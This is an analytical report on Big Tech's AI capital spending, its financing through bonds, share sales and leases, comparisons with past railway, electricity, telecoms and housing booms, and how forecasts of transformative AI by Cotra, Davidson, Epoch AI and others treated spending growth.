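The companies first cut what they pay their shareholders. Globes reports that the five returned 27.4% of their operating cash flow (about $115 billion) through dividends and share buybacks in the first nine months of 2025, and 9.3% (about $50 billion) in the same months of 2026. They raised dividends but cut buybacks by 83%, and Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares. They can free up little more cash this way unless they start cutting dividends.

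They have also raised a great deal of money from outside:

| Source of money | Amount ($ billion) | Period or status |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of the five companies | 218 | First nine months of 2026 |
| Alphabet's share sales | up to 84.75 | Announced in June 2026 |
| Meta's share sales | up to 97.5 | Announced in October 2026 |
| Oracle's borrowing and share sales | 43 and 5 | Fiscal year to May 2026 |
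| SpaceX's lease of chips from an Apollo affiliate | about 40 | Announced in October 2026 |

The bond total comes from LaC News24 (2026), which also reports a Goldman Sachs forecast of another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. The five companies issued far more debt than they needed to cover a $14 billion deficit and $50 billion in payments to shareholders. They can use the rest to repay older debt, invest in other companies or prepare for higher capex. Alphabet, for example, raised $41.1 billion by selling bonds and shares in a quarter when its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion.

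Meta is selling $25 billion of ordinary shares and about $12.5 billion of preferred shares, which buyers can convert into ordinary ones, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). From 2027 it may also gradually sell up to $60 billion of non-voting shares at market prices. Three of its chip suppliers, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, may buy up to $5 billion of the ordinary shares. Some investors worry that the suppliers are helping to finance purchases of their own products, but $5 billion is only about 5% of the planned total.

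Leasing shifts the purchase to another company. In the SpaceX deal, an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo buys the chips and servers, and SpaceX pays to use them. SpaceX needs less cash upfront but must keep paying even if demand for AI falls. GlobalData also lists private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks or bond markets) and special-purpose vehicles (separate companies that borrow to build one project).

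Investors have started to distinguish between companies. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October and received orders for about $115 billion. Globes reports that its longest bond, due in 2066, pays 1.05 percentage points more than US government debt, compared with about 1.33 points for a 40-year Alphabet bond. The credit-rating agency S&P kept Meta's high rating of AA− but changed its outlook from stable to negative. It expects Meta to have a cash deficit of $71 billion in 2027 and to cover its entire 2028 deficit with debt. Meta disputes that assessment.

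Share prices fell more sharply. The four hyperscalers lost nearly $900 billion of market value after their results, according to Finance.ua, with Alphabet down about 13% and Amazon and Meta about 7% each. Cash was only part of the reason. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's search revenue grew 12%, when analysts had expected 15%. Still, Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, and its shares held their value.

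### When capex overtook operating cash flow

Epoch AI uses official filings to compare the five companies' operating cash flow with their cash purchases of property and equipment. The Decoder reports that capex was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

The Reuters tally allows a check on that date. Working backwards from its growth rate and surplus, the five had about $421 billion of operating cash flow and $277 billion of capex in the first nine months of 2025. If capex grows by a factor *g* a year and operating cash flow by a factor *h*, the two are equal after

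*t* = ln(421 ÷ 277) ÷ ln(*g* ÷ *h*) years

counted from the middle of that period, in mid-May 2025.

| Growth rates used | Capex growth per year | Operating cash flow growth per year | Date of crossing | Capex as share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend | 70% | 23% | Late August 2026 | 2.2% |
| Actual growth from 2025 to 2026 | 101% | 29% | Late April 2026 | 2.2% |

The actual crossing came in the second quarter because capex grew faster than its trend. Second-quarter capex was about $177 billion, which is also 2.2% of GDP at an annual rate. This figure is the nine-month total minus roughly $150 billion for the first quarter and $230 billion for the third.

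The crossing happened to fall at that percentage, but the cash limit keeps moving. The five companies' operating cash flow rose from about 1.8% of GDP in the first nine months of 2025 to 2.4% in the third quarter of 2026. If cash flow continues to grow faster than the economy, the companies will be able to spend a larger share of GDP without outside money.

The next table continues Epoch AI's trends from the third quarter of 2026 and assumes that nominal GDP grows by 5.5% a year. All amounts are annual rates.

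| Quarter | Capex ($ billion) | Operating cash flow ($ billion) | Shortfall ($ billion) | Capex as share of GDP | Shortfall as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2026 (actual) | 920 | 796 | 124 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Q3 2027 | 1,560 | 980 | 590 | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Q3 2028 | 2,660 | 1,200 | 1,450 | 7.2% | 4.0% |

Borrowing can sustain capex growth of 70% a year only briefly. If investors provide $800 billion on top of operating cash flow, equal to about one year of that cash flow, the money runs out around March 2028, when capex is 6% of GDP. Twice as much lasts about seven months longer. Capex growth therefore has to slow before the end of the decade unless operating cash flow grows much faster than 23% a year.

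### Forecasts for 2027 to 2029

Analysts already expect capex growth to slow. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers' capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, with free cash flow of about −$163 billion, according to LaC News24. Those figures imply operating cash flow of $1 trillion. The capex would be about 3.4% of US GDP, well below the level implied by the 70% trend.

In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026), Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, reports that other analysts on average expect hyperscaler capex to rise from 1.4% of GDP in 2025 to 3.1% in 2027 and then stay at roughly 3% until 2029. On that forecast, capex grows only as fast as the economy after 2027. If operating cash flow keeps growing by 19–23% a year, it will exceed 3% of GDP during 2028, and the companies will again be able to pay for their capex out of it.

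Such forecasts change quickly. According to The Next Web (2026), the average forecast of AI capex for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. In July, analysts expected the five companies' capex to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their operating cash flow by about $340 billion. The gap of about $194 billion would use up the companies' 2025 surplus but leave them near balance. Bank of America's estimate is considerably worse.

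The companies have given few figures. Alphabet expects its capex to rise significantly in 2027, and analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Oracle expects its capex to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and expects to need no outside money for growth from fiscal 2029, according to the Taiwanese news site udn (2026). Meta gave no forecast for 2027 but said in its filing that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026).

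### Will a shortage of cash stop the spending?

Negative free cash flow does not force a company to stop building. Calcbench's *The Stunning Capex of AI Hyperscalers in Context* (2026) points out that Amazon's capex also exceeded its operating cash flow in 2021 and 2022, and Amazon recovered. In February, Calcbench suggested that growth in operating cash flow might narrow the gap in 2026 too, assuming the recent average growth rate of 18.7%. The companies' operating cash flow grew 29% over nine months, but they still fell into deficit because they raised their capex plans.

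Revenue from the new data centres is the main reason to expect another recovery. In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. CFi.CN's *北美云厂商Capex激增拖累现金流 但AI订单2.5万亿锁定长期增长* (2026) reports that four cloud companies have unfilled orders worth $2.5 trillion, and that some brokers expect their operating cash flow to recover in 2027 and 2028 as more capacity opens.

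Amazon projects that its cloud division, which has annual revenue of $184 billion, will grow by over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. At 40%, revenue would reach about $360 billion after two years. If the division keeps its present operating margin of 39%, its yearly operating profit would rise by $68 billion, and cash would rise by more, since depreciation takes no cash. That would more than cover Amazon's twelve-month deficit of $42.4 billion if capex stayed where it is. A 50% increase in capex would cost an extra $110 billion a year, which the additional profit would not cover.

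The orders are also less certain than they look, because some of the largest come from AI labs, which themselves depend on investors. The labs' three contracts with Microsoft and Amazon from late 2025 totaled $318 billion at signing, about an eighth of the $2.5 trillion. If investors stopped financing the labs, the cloud companies would lose revenue just when it became harder for them to raise money too.

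The evidence favours the view that the companies can still borrow more. Meta has $82 billion in cash and securities against $81 billion of long-term debt, so Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, sees no danger of it running short of cash soon. If the five companies together took on an extra $800 billion of debt at 6% interest, it would cost them $48 billion a year, about 6% of their current operating cash flow. They could afford this, although the weaker ones would pay higher interest and could lose their high credit ratings.

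St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, they write that investors' capacity for risk may have reached its limit and could shrink. But their paper is about running AI models more efficiently and doesn't measure investor demand. Microsoft's own bond sale drew orders for more than four times the amount on offer, which is evidence against a general limit in October 2026. The reaction to Alphabet and Meta suggests that investors may refuse individual companies, or charge them more, well before they refuse the industry.

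Existing commitments make it harder for the companies to slow their spending if that happens. Alphabet has promised $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion for leases and other obligations that have not yet started, according to udn. Meta's future commitments total about $825 billion. These payments are spread over many years, but a company that has signed for chips and buildings may have to borrow on bad terms to pay for them.

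A government could provide more money than private investors will, which could raise the financial limit considerably but would not support the recent growth rate for long. At Apollo's peak share of GDP, about 0.9% a year, a public programme would spend roughly $290 billion in 2026, more than twice the five companies' annualised shortfall in the third quarter. If capex kept growing at 70% a year, the shortfall would exceed that amount in the first half of 2027.

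### One company's cash and a training run at the ceiling

For a single company, cash is a tighter limit than Cotra's ceiling. Alphabet's operating cash flow over the twelve months to September 2026 was about $180 billion, or 0.55% of US GDP. A run at the ceiling would cost $325 billion, nearly two years of that cash flow. The $1.6 trillion cluster needed to complete the run in a year would cost nine years of cash flow.

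The gap could close much earlier than 2040, the year by which Cotra expected a single company to be able to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on an AI project. If Alphabet's operating cash flow grew by 23% a year, it would reach 1% of GDP in about 2030. At 13%, its growth rate over the first nine months of 2026, it would get there in late 2034. Alphabet would then generate enough cash in a year to pay for the run if it spent money on nothing else, but it would still need to borrow or rent most of the cluster.

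None of this limits the largest runs of 2026, which probably cost between $1 billion and $6 billion. Even $6 billion is only about 3% of Alphabet's yearly operating cash flow. A company short of money could cut back on warehouses, customer services or experiments and still pay for a larger final run. A financial squeeze would affect training mainly at the AI labs, which have no search or retail business to fund them, by limiting the size of the clusters they can rent.

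### Chips, power and late deliveries

Supply shortages are already delaying some of the spending that companies can afford. Microsoft's third-quarter capex was $45.2 billion instead of the $50 billion it had expected, because outside suppliers delivered late. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply, Chittum reports, and Microsoft expects its capex to rise again in the next three quarters. Shortages of advanced chips and of electricity for data centres continue across the industry, according to The Standard's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*.

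Amazon's chief executive told investors that the company is installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "customers are gobbling it up". If he is right, Amazon could sell more capacity than it can install, and more money would not help until it had more chips, buildings and power.

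A shortage can raise capex, as scarce memory chips did at Amazon. In the 2020 model's terms, expensive memory means fewer FLOP per dollar, so capex rises as a share of GDP without a matching increase in the computation available for training.

Finance.ua reports that SpaceX intends to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, about 0.8% of that year's US GDP and three times the company's total capex for 2026. At $38 billion per gigawatt, this would pay for about 7 GW of IT power, more than four times the capacity projected for Colossus 2 in early 2027. The plan would test the limits of cash flow, credit and supply, because SpaceX would have to find the money and then obtain the chips and electricity within a year.

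## Past investment booms and what they say about a limit

Past investment booms peaked at about 1% to more than 7% of GDP, so they show no fixed ceiling on an industry's spending. British railway companies spent 7.3% of GDP in 1847, more than three times the share of US GDP that the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Single projects have been far smaller. One of Britain's main railway lines cost a total of about 1% of one year's GDP, spent over five years.

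### How large earlier booms became

The British figures come from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), which gives railway investment and GDP for every year from 1830 to 1860. For American railways, Justin Fox, in an article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), divided the economist Ulmer's investment series by modern estimates of GDP. Ahamed's *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026) gives a second estimate. The electricity figures come from Ulmer's *Long Cycles* (1960). The telecoms and housing figures come from Slok.

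| Boom | Peak share of GDP | Duration | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 7.3% (1847) | Above 2% of GDP from 1845 to 1850 | Share prices collapsed; investment fell to 1.7% of GDP by 1852 |
| US railways | 5–6% (early 1870s) | Three booms between 1869 and 1896 | Panics in 1873 and 1893; investment fell to 0.3% of GDP after the second |
| US electric power companies | about 0.7% (nine-year average around 1927) | Ten years of growth from 1917 | Investment fell 61% by 1936, after inflation |
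| US telecoms | 1.2% (2000) | Late 1990s | Collapse and a mild recession |
| All US computers, software and communications equipment | 4.6% (end of 2000) | 1995 to 2000 | The same collapse |
| US housing | 6.6% (2005) | Mid-1990s to 2005 | 3.0% of GDP by the end of 2008, and a severe recession |

The electricity share is a rough calculation, which divides Ulmer's $713 million by a 1929 GDP of about $105 billion.

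Slok argues that AI stands out more for its speed than its size. Analysts forecast that hyperscaler capex will rise by about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year between 2025 and 2027, compared with 0.5 for housing at its fastest and 0.15 for telecoms. But British railway investment rose from 1.0% of GDP in 1844 to 7.3% in 1847, or about two points a year, so the AI boom is not the fastest on record.

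These booms all stopped because investors lost confidence in the returns, not because spending had reached a particular share of GDP. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how American railway companies in the 1870s offered more bonds than investors wanted to buy. According to Ahamed, bonds had paid for more than three-quarters of the construction, and within two years of the 1873 panic a third of all railway bonds had stopped paying interest.

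Spending can also continue after investors lose confidence. British railway investment in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845, although shareholders had lost heavily by then. Odlyzko explains that companies preferred to finish their lines and earn a little rather than abandon them and earn nothing.

### Disagreements about the same boom

Estimates of the telecoms peak differ by a factor of about two. Slok puts it at 1.2% of GDP, and the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom Fox cites, at 1%. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak, which implies that it was about 2.2% of GDP. The hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026 is just above the telecoms peak by Goldman's estimate and almost twice the peak by Slok's.

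The 4.6% for all information technology comes from BEA data and includes the software and office computers of every American business. Ahamed uses a similar figure, a rise from 3% to nearly 5% of GDP, to describe the building of the fibre-optic network, but telecoms accounted for only part of that spending. By the first quarter of 2026, the BEA category had reached 4.9% of GDP, above its old peak.

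Ahamed and Fox both put American railway investment at an average of about 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s, but Ahamed puts the peak at nearly 5% and Fox at nearly 6%. Nobody measured GDP at the time, so both rely on later reconstructions. A chart by the investment firm Vanguard shows railways peaking at only about 1.3%. The chart starts each boom at zero and its scale includes negative values, so it must show the change since the boom began rather than the level.

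Larger figures for the British boom usually add several years together. Odlyzko's yearly amounts for 1845 to 1850 total 28% of one year's GDP. In another paper, Odlyzko puts the investment at 15–20%, which would match the total for the three peak years alone. Semafor quotes a range of 6–20% for railways in the 1840s and calls it a share of capital spending, which is probably wrong because railways made up half of all British investment in 1847.

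The figure for electrification is the least certain. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that electrification had led to an investment boom of up to 2% of GDP, almost three times the share calculated from Ulmer's data. Ulmer counted only the power companies, while a broader estimate could include the motors and wiring that factories bought. All the industries in his study, including railways and telephones, invested $3.0 billion in 1929, or 2.9% of GDP.

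### Goldman Sachs's range of 2–5%

In August 2026 Goldman Sachs wrote that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies (those that most of the economy eventually uses) had peaked at 2–5% of GDP. Its estimate for US AI investment in 2026 is 1.8% of GDP, just below that range. *Don't fear the AI bubble* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the firm used the same range in October 2025 to argue that AI spending was sustainable.

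The range covers the railways, the electrification of the 1920s and the internet boom of the late 1990s, according to eWeek's *AI Boom Barely Begun, Goldman Sachs Says*. Three cases are too few to establish a limit, and the range depends on how broadly one defines each boom. It would start at 1.2% if it used Slok's figure for telecoms instead of all information technology, and end at 7.3% if it included Britain. Goldman Sachs has also used other thresholds, such as "1.5% of GDP or greater" in December 2025.

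All three technologies also succeeded, so the range shows how much investors spent on inventions that changed the economy. It cannot show whether AI will become one of them. Telecoms investment collapsed from a level much lower than 5%, so spending below 5% is not necessarily safe.

### What an industry's peak says about one project

The peaks show that an economy can sustain very large investment for a few years. Britain's peak share, 7.3% of GDP, would be about $2.4 trillion in the American economy of 2026. A year-long training run at Cotra's ceiling would need a cluster worth $1.6 trillion, about two-thirds of that amount. Past booms therefore give no reason to think that the resources could not exist.

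But one buyer would have to control them all. The British money came from thousands of individuals and went to many competing companies, some of which built lines for the same traffic. Housing is an even clearer case, because millions of households each bought a separate home. The better comparison for Cotra's project is a single railway or canal:

| Project | Funder | Total cost (% of one year's GDP) | Result |
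|---|---|---|---|
| London and Birmingham Railway, 1830s | Private investors | 1% | Finished in five years |
| Northern Pacific Railroad, early 1870s | Private investors | 1.2% planned, 0.2% raised | Its sponsor's bank failed in 1873 |
| Panama Canal, finished in 1914 | US government | 1% | Finished |
| One AI project at Cotra's limit | One developer | 5% over five years | – |

The figures for the London and Birmingham line and the canal come from Odlyzko. The Northern Pacific's shares of GDP are based on Ahamed's account, in which $400 million was nearly 5% of GDP. On that basis, the $100 million that the banker Jay Cooke promised to raise was about 1.2% of GDP.

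Cooke was the most prominent banker in the country and had sold $2 billion of government bonds during the Civil War. By the beginning of 1873 he had raised only $14 million for the railway. He then used his own bank's deposits to keep construction going, until the large New York banks refused to lend to him and his bank closed. He failed near the peak of the railway boom, when the industry was spending several times his target every year. Evidently, investors who are willing to fund an industry will not necessarily fund a single project in it, even at a quarter of the total Cotra allows.

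Cooke's failure is weak evidence about AI, however. His railway ran through thinly populated country, and the Franco-Prussian War had disrupted the European markets that usually bought American bonds. A developer with a convincing path to transformative AI could offer investors much more. The London and Birmingham Railway shows that private investors will finance a project costing 1% of GDP if they expect a good return. But that sum covered the whole line, while Cotra's 1% would cover only the use of a cluster during one training run.

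### Railways last for decades and AI chips for a few years

Fox points out that Americans still use fibre-optic cable from the 1990s and some railway infrastructure from 1873, but will have little use for the AI chips of 2025 even a decade from now. Kedrosky, quoted by Willison (2025), also contrasts AI chips with "century-long infrastructure". *Regularization of Business Investment in the Electric Utility Industry* (Morehouse, 1954) gives average service lives of 35 to 40 years or more for power plants.

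The same yearly spending therefore builds up much less equipment in an AI boom. In an economy that is not growing, steady investment produces

Equipment in use = yearly investment × life of the equipment

Investing 2% of GDP a year builds up a stock of equipment worth 80% of GDP if the equipment lasts 40 years, but only 10% if it lasts five.

One year of American AI investment, at 1.8% of GDP, is only a quarter the size of British railway investment at its 1847 peak of 7.3%, but it would cost more each year to replace. If railway assets last 40 years, replacing what Britain built in 1847 costs 0.18% of GDP a year. At Epoch AI's prices, computing equipment makes up about 68% of a data centre's cost. If that equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts 25, the owner must replace about 15% of the total value each year, which comes to 0.27% of GDP for the American investment.

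The short lives of AI chips could make an AI boom peak earlier, because investors need to recover their money within a few years. They could also keep spending from falling as far afterwards. A finished railway needs little new investment, whereas a company that wants to maintain its computing capacity must keep buying chips. Lee and Greenbaum estimate in *Tracking Trillions* (2026) that small changes in how often companies replace AI chips would change total spending by hundreds of billions of dollars.

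Asset life also affects how much of an industry's capex counts towards the cost of a training run. A three-month run uses up 5% of the value of a cluster that lasts five years, but would use up only 0.6% if the cluster lasted 40 years. Short-lived chips therefore bring the cost of a run closer to the price of the cluster, though still far below it.

After a crash, an AI lab might be able to rent unused chips cheaply, much as later internet companies benefited from surplus fibre. In the 2020 model, this would raise FLOP per dollar while investment was falling. The benefit would last only until the chips wore out or newer ones made them uneconomic.

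### A national project with one funder

No government has yet tried to fund an AI project on the scale Cotra imagined. The closest test is Epoch AI's July 2025 estimate, mentioned above, of what an American national project could achieve with $244 billion a year (0.8% of GDP) for three years. The total budget is roughly half of Cotra's limit for a project.

Epoch AI calculated the size of the final run in two ways. In one, the project spends 80% of its budget on chips, whose performance per dollar improves by 30% a year. It uses all of them for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, which gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. In the other, the government pools most of the AI chips that American companies would have bought anyway. Epoch AI extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and arrived at the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

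Its overall estimate lies between the two, at 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 and 500 times the largest run known when Epoch AI was writing. Under Cotra's original assumptions about spending and chip prices, the largest run would not reach this size until about 2035. A run of this size would exceed her median for the single-lifetime anchor, 10^28 FLOP, but be well below her medians for the other five anchors.

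Even so, the run's cost of about $40 billion, calculated above, is only an eighth of the spending ceiling. A funder can therefore spend nearly 1% of GDP a year on AI without paying for a single run that costs that much.

The four hyperscalers plan to spend about as much in 2026 as the government project would in three years. The government would add central control of the machines. Epoch AI estimates that pooling existing resources would give the largest project four to five times as much computation, even without additional spending, and would allow larger training runs about a year earlier.

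Epoch AI was testing physical limits, so it assumed the money and political support would be available. It estimated that the cluster would need 7.4 GW of power, less than the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity that companies planned to install in 2027. The 7.4 GW estimate may be too low. At Epoch AI's later price of $38 billion per gigawatt, the project's $732 billion would buy about 19 GW of computing equipment, which would be much harder to power.

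The date was also optimistic, because a project that started at the end of 2026 could not spend three annual budgets by the end of 2027. Epoch AI itself warned that such large purchases could raise chip prices, that a war over Taiwan could cut off supply, and that researchers would need time for smaller test runs before risking the full cluster on one model.

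## Forecasts since 2022: how the spending assumptions were revised

Forecasts published since 2022 put transformative AI, or something close to it, ten to twenty years earlier than Cotra's 2020 model did. This is mainly because the forecasters lowered their estimates of the computation required, or found that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra had assumed. Higher spending explains little of the change.

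### Cotra's revision of August 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She also thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 had become a little less likely. Lower spending in 2025 should push the dates later, so changes to other parts of her forecast must have far outweighed that effect.

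Cotra's most important change was to require less of a transformative model. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research above all. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because such a system would speed up the development of everything else. One field should be easier to automate than all of them, so a smaller model might be sufficient. She also thought a model could learn this work mostly from short tasks, which need far less training computation than tasks lasting months.

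In the simple calculation above, a system that becomes affordable in 2040 needs 11.2 fewer doublings of effective compute than one that becomes affordable in 2052. Cotra's tenfold correction to FLOP per dollar accounts for 3.3 of those doublings. A compute requirement about 240 times lower would account for the rest, and neighbouring neural-network anchors in her model differ by more than that. Starting from a $300 million run in 2025 rather than a $1 billion one delays a 2040 date by only 1.3 years.

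Cotra also criticised her own spending forecast for relying on simple trend lines for spending, hardware and algorithms, without allowing for the money that useful AI products would attract into research. That investment would make chips and algorithms improve faster than the trend. She estimated a roughly 15% chance that training a transformative model would cost less than $10 billion, about 4% of the ceiling at the time.

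In reply to a reader, she called the spending boom "pretty unsustainable" unless it led to transformative AI. If that had not happened by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would find it hard to keep increasing the amount quickly.

### When one run would cost 1% of GDP

In January 2023, Epoch AI estimated when the cost of the largest training run would exceed Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, or $233 billion based on 2021 GDP. The estimate counted only the cost of the hardware used in the final run.

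One projection started from a $3.27 million run in 2022 and extended the growth rate of all 124 systems in the data set, about 3.1 times a year. It reached the threshold in 2032, with a 90% range of 2031 to 2036. The author's best guess started from $380 million in 2025, with growth of 1.6 times a year, and reached the threshold in 2040, with a much wider range of 2033 to 2062.

The slower rate came partly from 25 unusually large systems trained since late 2015. Two early versions of DeepMind's Go-playing program cost so much for their time that they made later growth look slower. Cottier and colleagues' later estimate for frontier models, 2.4 times a year, lies between the two rates. The starting figure is much closer to the $490 million that Epoch AI later estimated for Grok 4 than Cotra's $1 billion is.

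### Davidson's model: spending that responds to AI

Cotra's spending schedule rises at the same rate whether or not AI is making money. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy changed this in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), using an approach he describes as inspired by Cotra's. His model also lets AI systems speed up research on chips and algorithms.

Davidson assumed that spending on training would at first grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year, compared with Cotra's 1.4. By his own figures, spending on the largest runs had roughly tripled each year over the previous decade, so he was assuming a considerable slowdown.

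The slowdown ends once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive work. Davidson assumes that investors then recognise its economic potential and increase spending on training and on hardware and software research more quickly. Spending keeps growing at this faster rate until it reaches a ceiling, which he set as a share of world output instead of American output, as in the 2020 model.

This feedback shortens the last stage of the forecast most. According to Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform 20% of them. If effective compute grew 2.5 times a year, roughly the rate in his model before the acceleration, that increase would take ten years. His median estimate was three years, which would require effective compute to grow more than 20 times a year.

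Astral Codex Ten gives the model's median date as 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's. Spending cannot explain the whole difference, because AI systems that help with research also bring the date forward.

### Models based on returns, and AI 2027

Epoch AI built two forecasting models. The direct approach, from 2023, replaces Cotra's brain comparisons with scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves as developers train it with more computation. It uses these laws to estimate how much training a model would need for its text to be very hard to tell from a human's. Spending on a training run grows at a set rate up to a set share of economic output, much as in Cotra's model.

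GATE (2025) drops the fixed ceiling. It models an economy that divides output between consumption and investment, and invests more in AI as long as the expected return justifies it. Cotra had told an early reader of her draft that a more detailed spending estimate would work roughly like this.

If a model sets investment according to its expected return, its spending forecast depends heavily on what investors believe about AI and on whether anyone will lend them the money. Suppose, for example, that a cluster lasts five years and does work worth 0.5% of world output, or about $600 billion a year. It would earn $3 trillion before running costs, so an investor who was sure of the result could pay $1.6 trillion for it, which is the price of the cluster needed for a year-long run at Cotra's ceiling. An investor who gave the project only a one-in-three chance of working would expect to earn $1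 trillion and would refuse.

The forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, starts from the supply of chips. It projects that the world's AI computing capacity will grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year and reach ten times its early-2025 level by the end of 2027, when the leading company will hold 15–20% of the total. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The forecast covers less than three years and has no ceiling tied to GDP. Its company figures include all the computing capacity a company owns or rents, which is far more than the company uses for one final training run.

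### The 2025 update of Davidson's model

In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer data into Davidson's model. The data showed effective compute growing by a factor of about 12 a year, compared with about 2.5 in the original model. Physical computation in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of 4–5 a year, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Crox attributed the growth in physical computation to spending, which rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and to hardware, which became 35–60% more cost-effective each year.

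Crox also reduced the compute requirement. He judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% would take a millionfold increase in effective compute. Starting from what existing systems could do, Crox lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

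| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The lower requirement moves the date more than all the faster growth rates combined, but it is less certain. Crox thought AI could plausibly already automate anywhere from 1% to 10% of tasks, and acknowledged that the figure was hard to base on evidence.

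Crox then built three scenarios outside the interactive model. The aggressive scenario keeps growth at current rates and reaches full automation in 2026. The central one reaches it in 2027 or 2028, and the conservative one in 2035. His overall mean was 2030. The aggressive date now looks too early, because less than three months of 2026 remain and people still supervise most AI research.

Crox did not think spending could keep growing 2.5 times a year beyond about 2030, though he set no ceiling as a percentage of GDP. By then a leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres that train its next model, and about as much again to serve customers. He considered a total approaching $1 trillion unlikely unless AI seemed very close to matching humans. His central scenario therefore slows the growth of computation from 2025, and slows algorithmic progress at half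 that rate.

Crox's central scenario has companies training the best models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion. Colossus 2 already costs nearly five times that, and Crox later agreed that the data centres would probably be more expensive than he had assumed. His forecast for the final run can still be right if the run takes about 5% of a lab's computing budget, as with GPT-4.5, rather than half. But the forecast then no longer shows that a lab can afford the run, because the lab also has to pay for everything else.

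The forecasts that give figures for spending compare as follows:

| Forecast | Starting level | Growth per year | Limit on spending | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | 1.4× | 1% of US GDP | Largest final run |
| Epoch AI, 2023, all systems | $3.27 million in 2022 | 3.1× | None | Hardware for the largest final run |
| Epoch AI, 2023, best guess | $380 million in 2025 | 1.6× | None | Hardware for the largest final run |
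| Davidson, 2023 | – | 1.6×, then faster | A share of world output | Training, and research on chips and algorithms |
| Crox, 2025 | about $10 billion for a data centre in 2027 | 2.5×, slowing from 2025 | None fixed | Training computation |

### How much of the 2020 model's error came from spending

In a February 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared these assumptions with the observed trends. Cotra assumed spending would grow by a factor of 1.4 a year and Davidson assumed 1.6, while the observed figure was 1.7. He concluded that both were close on spending and the price of computation but badly wrong on algorithms, which improved by 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%.

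Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. That seems to be a slip, since 3.6 is also his figure for the observed growth in computation before any gain from algorithms. Cotra's own rates multiply to about 2.5, which agrees with Crox. Measured in doublings, the gap between 2.5 and the observed 10.7 divides like this:

| Source of growth | Cotra's rate per year | Observed rate per year | Share of the gap |
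|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× | 56% |
| Spending on chips and data centres | 1.4× | 1.7× | 12% |
| Cheaper computation and longer runs | 1.3× | 2.1× | 32% |
| Effective compute | 2.5× | 10.7× | 100% |

The 12% understates spending's share of the gap because Alexander counts longer training runs separately, as a factor that Cotra and Davidson ignored. Cotra's unit is the cost of one run, and renting the same chips for twice as long costs twice as much. If hardware improved by 35–60% a year, as Crox estimated, the cost of a single run grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7 a year. This is consistent with Cottier and colleagues' figure of 2.4, and it raises spending's share to between 31% and 43%.

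The comparison is also unfair to Cotra because her growth rate of 1.4 times a year applies only after 2025. Most of the observed growth took place before then, and her figures for those years were, if anything, too high. Her spending assumptions therefore had not made the forecast too slow by 2025, and they will do so only if costs keep growing faster than 1.4 times a year.

Even then, the median date would hardly change. The next table puts the observed rates into the simple calculation from 2025 onwards, leaving the requirement and everything else as Cotra had them:

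| Change from 2025 | Date of a system first affordable in 2052 | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2052 | – |
| Cost of the largest run grows 2.5× a year | 2052 | 0 |
| Algorithms improve 3× a year | 2037 | 15 |
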